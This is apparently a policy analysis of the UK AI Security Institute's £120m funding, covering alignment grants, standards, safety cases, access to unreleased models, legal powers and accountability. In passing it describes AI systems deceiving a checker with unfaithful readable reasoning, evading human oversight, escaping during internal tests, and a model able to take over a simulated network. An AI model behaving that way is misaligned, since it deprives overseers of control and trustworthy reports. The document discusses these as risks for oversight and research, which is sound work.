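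Sharing the cost means British money can fund more research, but it also means that companies whose models the institute tests pay for part of its research programme. Their funding need not bias the results, since alignment research benefits the companies as well as the public. Bias is a greater risk in the choice of subjects, because a fund that depends on AI companies may hesitate to support a project likely to conclude that they should stop selling a product.

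In February the institute promised to open a second round of Alignment Project grants in the summer. It later wrote on the project's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The £120m could pay for a second round. Funding the 41 shortlisted projects that missed out, at the same average of £450,000, would cost about £18m, or 15% of the new money. But the reviewers may have had good reasons to reject them.

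### What one grant pays for

One of the 60 grants went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, for a system called Scientist AI. The system is meant to explain the world without pursuing goals of its own.

An ordinary language model learns by predicting text, which includes facts, opinions, jokes and lies. If thousands of people online repeat a false claim about a medicine, the model may learn it along with accurate information. LawZero wants to label training data with its source and how reliable that source is. The model could then learn that people on a forum made the claim without learning the claim as fact. The AI Security Institute hopes this will also make the model less likely to copy bad behaviour from human conversation.

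Scientist AI has two main components, one that proposes a hypothesis and one that checks it. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can read the exchange. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, meaning it should judge the hypothesis without pursuing any aims, which would leave it no obvious reason to deceive anyone.

The design could fail in at least two ways. The components might exchange readable sentences that do not reflect how they reached their conclusions, or the first component might become so much more capable than the checker that it could persuade the checker of something false. The grant funds research into whether the design works, and the institute's statement that it lays "essential groundwork" for aligning superintelligent systems is still a hope.

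Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of rules and incentives to AI. For example, they are studying whether an AI system could be made to behave better by making it forget certain things, which employers cannot do with people.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Many versions of a model can fit the same training data, and today it is hard to predict which one training will produce. Silverstein helped develop an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, developers might be able to steer training away from simple but misaligned solutions.

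The grants are less than a year old, so it is too early to expect much from them. The main danger is that they produce good papers that nobody uses. Universities reward publication, and a method that works on a small model may be too slow or expensive for a company's largest one. The institute tried to guard against this by scoring applications partly on "actionability" and asking applicants how their work would lead to change. The Stanford team also plans to test its optimiser at a meaningful scale. By 2028 the best evidence of success would be a developer using a method from one of the 60 projects to train or monitor a frontier model, rather than the number of papers published.

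### From a test method to a standard

A technical standard usually starts as one team's way of doing something. In February 2025, for example, the institute proposed principles for testing safeguards (AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*). Other testers can try such a method, find the unclear parts and agree on a common version, which a formal standards body may then take up. At the International Organization for Standardization, experts from many countries draft a text, and national bodies comment and vote on it. The process often takes years.

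Governments have begun to agree on common methods for evaluating AI. A network of ten members, formed in 2024, completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, although Chinese companies make many of the best downloadable models.

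Good standards give companies clear instructions, put general legal duties into practical terms and make test results comparable, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). But a company that ignores a standard does not break the law or become liable for fines or damages.

A contract can make a standard binding. If a hospital buys an AI system on condition that the supplier has tested it to a named standard, a supplier that skips the test has broken the contract. A regulator can also accept compliance with a standard as evidence that a company took reasonable care, or a law can set a general requirement for companies and leave the details to a standard.

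California, New York and the EU already have frameworks that require frontier developers to plan for the risks of using new models inside their own companies, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues. A standard could set out what an adequate plan under these laws contains, so the institute's work might become binding in California before it does in Britain.

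### The paper of 12 October

The institute set out its priorities in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026. Three weeks earlier, Burnham had promised to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. Narayan presented the paper as an initial view of the areas where the government wanted to see progress.

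The institute mainly argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that dangers now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. It calls for new technical practices and controls to deal with these dangers. It says it wants to work with developers and others, including its American counterpart, on best practice that could later become formal standards, and does not want to impose requirements on developers.

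The emphasis on development matters because a test shortly before release can come too late. AI companies use their newest models internally for weeks or months before the public sees them. Maheshwari and colleagues point out that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. A model in internal use may write the company's code or work on its next model, so it could do serious damage without ever being released.

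Safety cases could help at this stage. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. A developer might claim, for example, that a model in training cannot reach the internet. The developer would then have to describe the barriers, show the results of attempts to get past them and explain what would make it stop the training.

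The institute has worked on safety cases since 2024. In September 2026 OpenAI published its own early guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which cover technical safeguards, working practices and incident investigation. OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It described full safety cases as an aspiration. The guidelines are a promising sign for safety cases but weak evidence of the institute's influence, because OpenAI could have taken the idea directly from aviation.

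The paper came out 12 days before the £120m was announced, so it is better treated as a starting point for the new funding than as a result of it. A fair test in 2028 would be how many of its priorities have become written methods and which developers have adopted them.

### Why standards fall behind

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that most standards for managing AI risk predate frontier AI and deal with systems built for one narrow task. It also found no stable scientific consensus on which to base new standards. A standard written now may fix a bad method in place, but waiting for agreement could leave developers without a standard for years.

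The institute's own work has quickly become outdated. In November 2024 it published a template for arguing that a model is safe because it cannot carry out serious cyber attacks. Two years later, OpenAI's best model could take over the institute's hardest simulated network. The developer of such a model can no longer make that argument and must instead show that the model's safeguards work.

The institute's July incident is another example. The institute later acknowledged that, before the incident, testers commonly gave models internet access and switched off the models' cyber filters. A standard agreed in June might well have recommended those settings. By October the institute had changed its practice and published the details, which it said it hoped would help others doing similar work. An organisation can revise its own guidance in two months, which a formal standards body would struggle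 to do.

Standards last longer if they describe a procedure rather than set numbers that will soon be wrong. A rule requiring testers to allow a model 2.5 million tokens would already be out of date, but one requiring tests at several token limits could last for years. Even then, somebody has to keep the text current. Participants in a workshop on Britain's AI cyber security code concluded that a year-old risk assessment might already be outdated (Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Aligning AI and Cybersecurity*).

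### Dividing the money

Because the Treasury's announcement did not divide the £120m among its three purposes, the institute's managers may have a good deal of freedom.

Testing has the quickest benefits. Results can help a company decide whether to release a model, and help it strengthen safeguards in systems that people already use, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. However, a result is mainly useful while people use the model, and the institute has to test each new model from scratch.

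The case for longer-term research is that testing alone never makes a model safer. In November 2026 MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the most capable models were advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. The international meeting behind *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which sought more public and private investment in safety research, was held partly to close that gap. Companies have some reason to pay for this work themselves, as OpenAI's £5.6m shows, but less reason to pay for research that helps their competitors just as much. The drawback of longer-term research is that it may take years, and some of it will produce nothing useful.

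Standards are cheap to write and can reach companies whose models the institute will never test. But careful developers may be the only ones who follow them. The quality of a standard also depends on the tests and research behind it.

Research and standards would also be less affected than the institute's current approach if companies gave it less access to their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warned that the access before release on which this approach depends was already under threat.

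A rough calculation suggests that the institute does not have to choose only one. If it spends the £120m over three years, twenty people working on standards would cost £9m, at the staff cost assumed earlier. Another Alignment Project of £27m, this time without partners, would bring the total to £36m, or 30% of the money. The remaining £84m would add £28m a year for testing and in-house research. Standards would therefore take little money from the other work, and the harder choice is between testing the next model and research that may only help with models several generations later.

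## What money cannot supply: access to models, legal powers and accountability

The institute cannot buy the unreleased models it needs for its most useful tests. Developers provide them voluntarily, and no British law requires them to continue. The £120m may help indirectly, because a better-equipped tester gives developers more useful results and therefore more reason to cooperate. But in September 2026 a request from the US government interrupted the institute's access, and a larger budget would not have prevented that.

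### What the institute can and cannot do

The institute has no legal power to demand a model, delay a release or order a fix. Ministers have no general power to halt a frontier model either. In its November 2026 report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework, including the lack of powers to obtain models and to restrict or halt their deployment.

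Suppose the institute finds on a Monday that a model due out on Friday would help a beginner break into a hospital's computers. Its staff can show the developer the evidence and suggest a fix. Narayan described this in April as part of their normal work. They can also warn ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre, so that hospitals have a few days to prepare. But the developer can still release the model on Friday if it thinks the institute is exaggerating. The institute could publish its findings, but criminals might learn from them what to try.

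Developers often have good reason to listen to the institute, since a company would rather fix a flaw quietly than have its customers discover it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, but that figure does not show how many the developers fixed.

Other laws apply once someone uses a model. In the same April answer, Narayan said the government wanted to regulate the vast majority of AI systems "at the point of use". The medicines regulator, for example, would regulate an AI system that reads hospital scans. This works less well for a frontier model, which has thousands of uses and may be dangerous before anyone has put it to a particular use. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls the existing law "patchy and confused". It finds that no single body coordinates the regulators,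 and that AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that use their systems.

### The September interruption

On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) wrote that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

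A senior American official told Politico that this had been US policy with every new frontier model. In May, however, a British minister had told the Commons that the institute engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, as Westminster Brief records. Both statements could be true if American agencies used to finish early enough to leave the institute some time before release, or if "engaged" meant less than a full test. Computer Weekly had already reported in 2024 that MPs were concerned that the institute had been unable to test some models before release, despite the voluntary agreement reached at Bletchley Park.

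The interruption lasted 17 days. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, the Cabinet Office announced that the institute was evaluating the latest models, following work with developers and the US government. The institute had kept some contact during the interruption, since it published its results on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September. But Moonshot launched Kimi K3 just 11 days before letting people download it, so a 17-day delay can use up all the time available for a test.

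### Agreements with developers

The UK government signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July. Both provide for cooperation, including with the institute, but neither is legally binding. Google DeepMind signed a research agreement with the institute in December 2025 and said it would share its models, data and ideas. The terms for individual tests, such as how many days the testers get, are generally not public, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company that withholds a model has broken a promise or done something its agreement allows.

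Access also varies in depth. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that developers, evaluators and governments use the same three terms to describe it. With black-box access, a tester can only send the model questions and read its answers. White-box access includes the model's internal workings, and grey-box access falls between the two. When the institute tested GPT-6 Astra with its cyber filters off, it had more access than an ordinary customer, but turning off the filters does not by itself reveal a model's internal workings.

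Two companies gave private evaluators closer access that autumn. On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
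| The institute | Models before release, if the developer agrees; sometimes with safeguards off | The institute chooses what to publish, but most of its terms with developers are private |
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six people | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Work inside the company, each within an agreed scope | Assessors publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

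Embedded evaluators can learn things that a test of a finished model would miss, such as how a company uses the model internally or what managers do after a warning. Anthropic likened METR's staff to resident bank examiners. The comparison overstates METR's power, because bank examiners work for a regulator that can legally demand documents and METR's staff are there by invitation.

On 30 November, Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's report on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Byrne did not name the evaluator, and Burnham's reply did not address the redactions. Readers cannot judge whether a redaction is narrow without knowing what the company removed. The institute could help if developers agreed to let its security-cleared staff read the missing passages and say publicly whether the redactions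 were justified.

Burnham told the same hearing that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk, "potentially embedded within the AI labs". He did not say whether they would come from the institute. At the staff cost assumed earlier, placing five institute specialists in each of four companies would cost about £3m a year, or £9m over three years. The institute can afford that, so the main obstacle is getting permission to place them there.

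### Expertise or legal powers

Ministers argue that a law's effect depends on the people who enforce it. In his October speech, Narayan said that Parliament's early laws to protect children in mills achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833, at first with only four inspectors. Narayan concluded that protecting people takes institutions with deep expertise as well as new laws. Similarly, a power to block dangerous AI models would be of little use if nobody in government could tell which models were dangerous.

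The example also supports the opposing argument. The inspectors of 1833 could enter a mill without the owner's permission and punish owners who broke the rules. The institute has far more technical expertise than they had, but it cannot enter an AI company's premises without permission or punish companies that break rules.

Trust is another reason to keep the institute as it is. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that making the AI Security Institute a regulator would threaten its status as a trusted, independent technical body. An engineer might describe a half-understood fault freely to a fellow researcher, but would probably consult a lawyer before telling someone who could fine the company. This is a serious objection to giving the institute powers to punish, but a weaker one to giving it a legal right to test models. Britain's air accident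 investigators can demand wreckage and records by law, while a separate regulator makes and enforces the safety rules. Parliament could give the institute a similar right of access and leave decisions about releasing models to someone else. The Tony Blair Institute favours a narrow law on frontier AI safety, with the AI Security Institute as an independent body outside the regulator.

Voluntary cooperation works well when a developer and the institute both think a model is dangerous. The critics' best argument is that when they disagree, the developer decides, even though it profits from the release and other people may bear most of the harm. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that decisions about acceptable risks must rest with a government accountable to Parliament. Byrne said in the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security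 risks* (2026) that "we cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control".

Critics disagree about who should hold the powers. ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed turning the institute into an independent regulator that could enforce safety standards for frontier models. The human rights committee wants a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). A new body would not affect the institute's research relationships, but it would need several years to recruit the expertise the institute already has and would compete with it for staff.

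Liz Kendall, a former technology secretary, supports independent checks on companies' safety claims but doubts that a British law could deal with the most serious risks. She points out in *Prepare or decline* (Kendall, 2026) that the most powerful models are in the United States and China, and that a catastrophic AI system could harm Britain from abroad. Parliament can still set conditions for products sold in Britain, as it does for foreign cars and medicines. But a company might respond by launching later in Britain, and the conditions would not stop people from downloading an open model.

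September's events show that a British law might have limited effect. If the law had required Anthropic and OpenAI to share their models, the companies would have had to choose between obeying it and following a request from the US government, and they might well have followed the request. A legal right would make access harder to refuse but would not guarantee it, so the business committee wants an international convention as well as domestic law.

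The institute told Burnham in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). An opponent of regulation could argue that officials would therefore have no sound test for blocking a release, but companies would also lack one for declaring a model safe. Much of the dispute is about who should have to prove their case when the evidence is poor. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are and how likely they are, so even a well-funded institute cannot settle the dispute by testing alone.

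### What businesses asked for

In *Autumn Budget 2026*, Callegari's (2026) round-up of reactions, Nik Kairinos of RAIDS AI called the half a billion pounds for AI safety and security encouraging but said much would depend on where it went. He wanted clear guidelines on using AI responsibly. He also suggested that businesses keep audit trails of what their AI does, monitor it continuously for unusual behaviour and keep people in charge of autonomous agents.

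The institute's £120m may do little for businesses that use AI agents. It pays mainly for the study of frontier models, whereas an accountancy firm needs to know which tasks it can safely give an agent and what records to keep. The institute's findings and its work on standards could help the government write that advice, but the Treasury did not promise guidance for ordinary users.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest another route, in which the institute would help private companies become trusted testers of AI and help set the requirements for firms that check systems used in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which certifies testing bodies, could then approve the firms that met those requirements. A hospital could hire an approved tester without understanding the tests itself. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that this would take the institute beyond its present remit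 and warn against overstretching its technical staff.

Others in the round-up wanted more for their own sectors. Ritam Gandhi, director of Studio Graphene, welcomed support for founders and asked for continued investment in AI capability. Tony Kounnis, chief executive of Face Int UK, called the lack of money for facial recognition "a glaring oversight". Their comments are little help in judging whether £120m is the right amount for the institute.

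### What the government plans to put into law

Labour has done less than it promised. In its first year in office, the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would soon consult on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records that it also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing. The institute still has none. With one, Parliament would have defined the institute's job in law, and a minister could not have changed it without Parliament's consent. The stated aim was to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, so the promise did not necessarily mean compulsory access to models.

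By autumn 2026 ministers were speaking more cautiously about legislation. In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) said that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He also denied having written to cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before. On 12 October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control. Without legislation, companies are not legally bound to follow that instruction. *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI* (Hughes and Lloyd, 2026) reports that, on the morning of the £120m announcement, he warned that technology barons must not be allowed to "let rip" with AI.

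The closest legislation is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. It would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. These organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and could face larger fines for poor security. In October the Cabinet Office said it would explore strengthening parts of the bill and the wider rules to address AI-related risks, including systems that evade human oversight.

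The only amendment the government specified on 30 November is much narrower. It commits ministers to reviewing whether the bill's rules should cover government services (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). It was prompted by a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham said AI tools had probably enabled. As ministers describe it, the bill would protect the likely victims of an attack, but would not oblige a developer to give the institute a model or to report that an agent had escaped during an internal test.

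Burnham created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, but did not announce a separate AI bill that day. He also set out four principles for an international agreement: people should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve the public good. He hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on them while Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027.

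An agreement among the G20 could deal with Kendall's objection, because the group includes both the United States and China. But G20 agreements are usually political promises, which a government can ignore without breaking the law, and Kendall thinks waiting until the leaders meet in November 2027 would be too slow. The government's reply to the ten gaps identified by the business committee will give an earlier sign of its intentions. Governments normally answer such reports within two months, which would mean by 18 January 2027.

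### How the public can judge the institute

The institute publishes much of its research and software, and some test results. It withholds other material to protect national security, companies' secrets and the value of its tests. These are good reasons, but outsiders cannot check how carefully the institute applies them. In April, for example, Narayan told Parliament that the institute had tested more than 30 models. Outsiders would learn far more from the annual count suggested earlier if it also named each model. The institute could add secret models once they are released.

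Publication can also depend on politics. The institute published the directors' letter of 29 November a day later because Burnham asked it to. If he had not, MPs might never have seen the warning. Anyone can request documents from the Cabinet Office under the Freedom of Information Act, but the exemptions for national security and commercial interests cover much of what the institute does.

Parliamentary committees can ask more searching questions, and several have taken an interest. On 13 October the business committee heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then from four AI companies, and finally from the institute and senior officials. This order was useful because MPs could put the former employees' claims to the companies and then ask the institute about the companies' answers. In September the science committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough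 and whether companies had to report incidents.

Neither committee mainly covers the Cabinet Office. The business committee formally examines the business department, and the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee normally examines the Cabinet Office. With three committees involved, each could assume that another is watching the institute's budget and results. The institute's staff are civil servants, who by convention speak for ministers when they appear before MPs, so an official who wants a new legal power cannot easily tell a committee that the minister is wrong to refuse it.

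The National Audit Office audits the Cabinet Office's accounts and can investigate whether a programme gives value for money. It could find out whether the institute spent the £120m on what the Treasury promised, how long recruitment took and whether the institute overpaid for computing. Other specialists would have to judge whether a hacking test was well designed. METR's planned review of the July incident is one such check, although METR also works closely with the companies whose models the institute tests.

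### Independence from ministers and companies

The institute has little formal independence from ministers, who control its budget and can change its remit. Being close to the Prime Minister gives it influence, as the response to the November letter shows. But the government also wants AI companies to invest in Britain and public services to use their products, so a minister may not welcome a report that a popular model is unsafe. Making the institute an arm's-length body, as the Tony Blair Institute proposes, would give it some more independence from ministers but might make it harder to get a warning to the Prime Minister overnight.

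The institute also has close links with the companies whose models it tests. It recruits from them, depends on them for access to models and accepts £5.6m from OpenAI for its grant programme. The government also relies on OpenAI and Anthropic for other things, such as credits for the new biosecurity laboratory. These links do not prove bias, and the institute published damaging findings about GPT-6 Astra in September and Anthropic's Mythos 5 in October, which a body serving the companies' interests would have been unlikely to do. However, outsiders cannot know whether it has softened or withheld other findings to protect its access.

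A dispute at another public body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, shows what conflict-of-interest safeguards to ask about. Its chair, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a global lobbying role with Anthropic and intended to stay on as chair. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this "a clear conflict of interest". The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked the government what assessment it had made beforehand, how it would stop confidential information from reaching the company, and when a conflict becomes too serious to manage by having someone sit out certain decisions.

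The same questions apply to the institute, whose testers learn about several competing companies' unreleased models. It could publish its senior staff's financial interests, the rules on which models former company employees may test, and how long staff must wait before joining a developer they have evaluated. These measures would cost almost nothing and would matter more as the £120m brings in new specialists, many probably from the same few companies.
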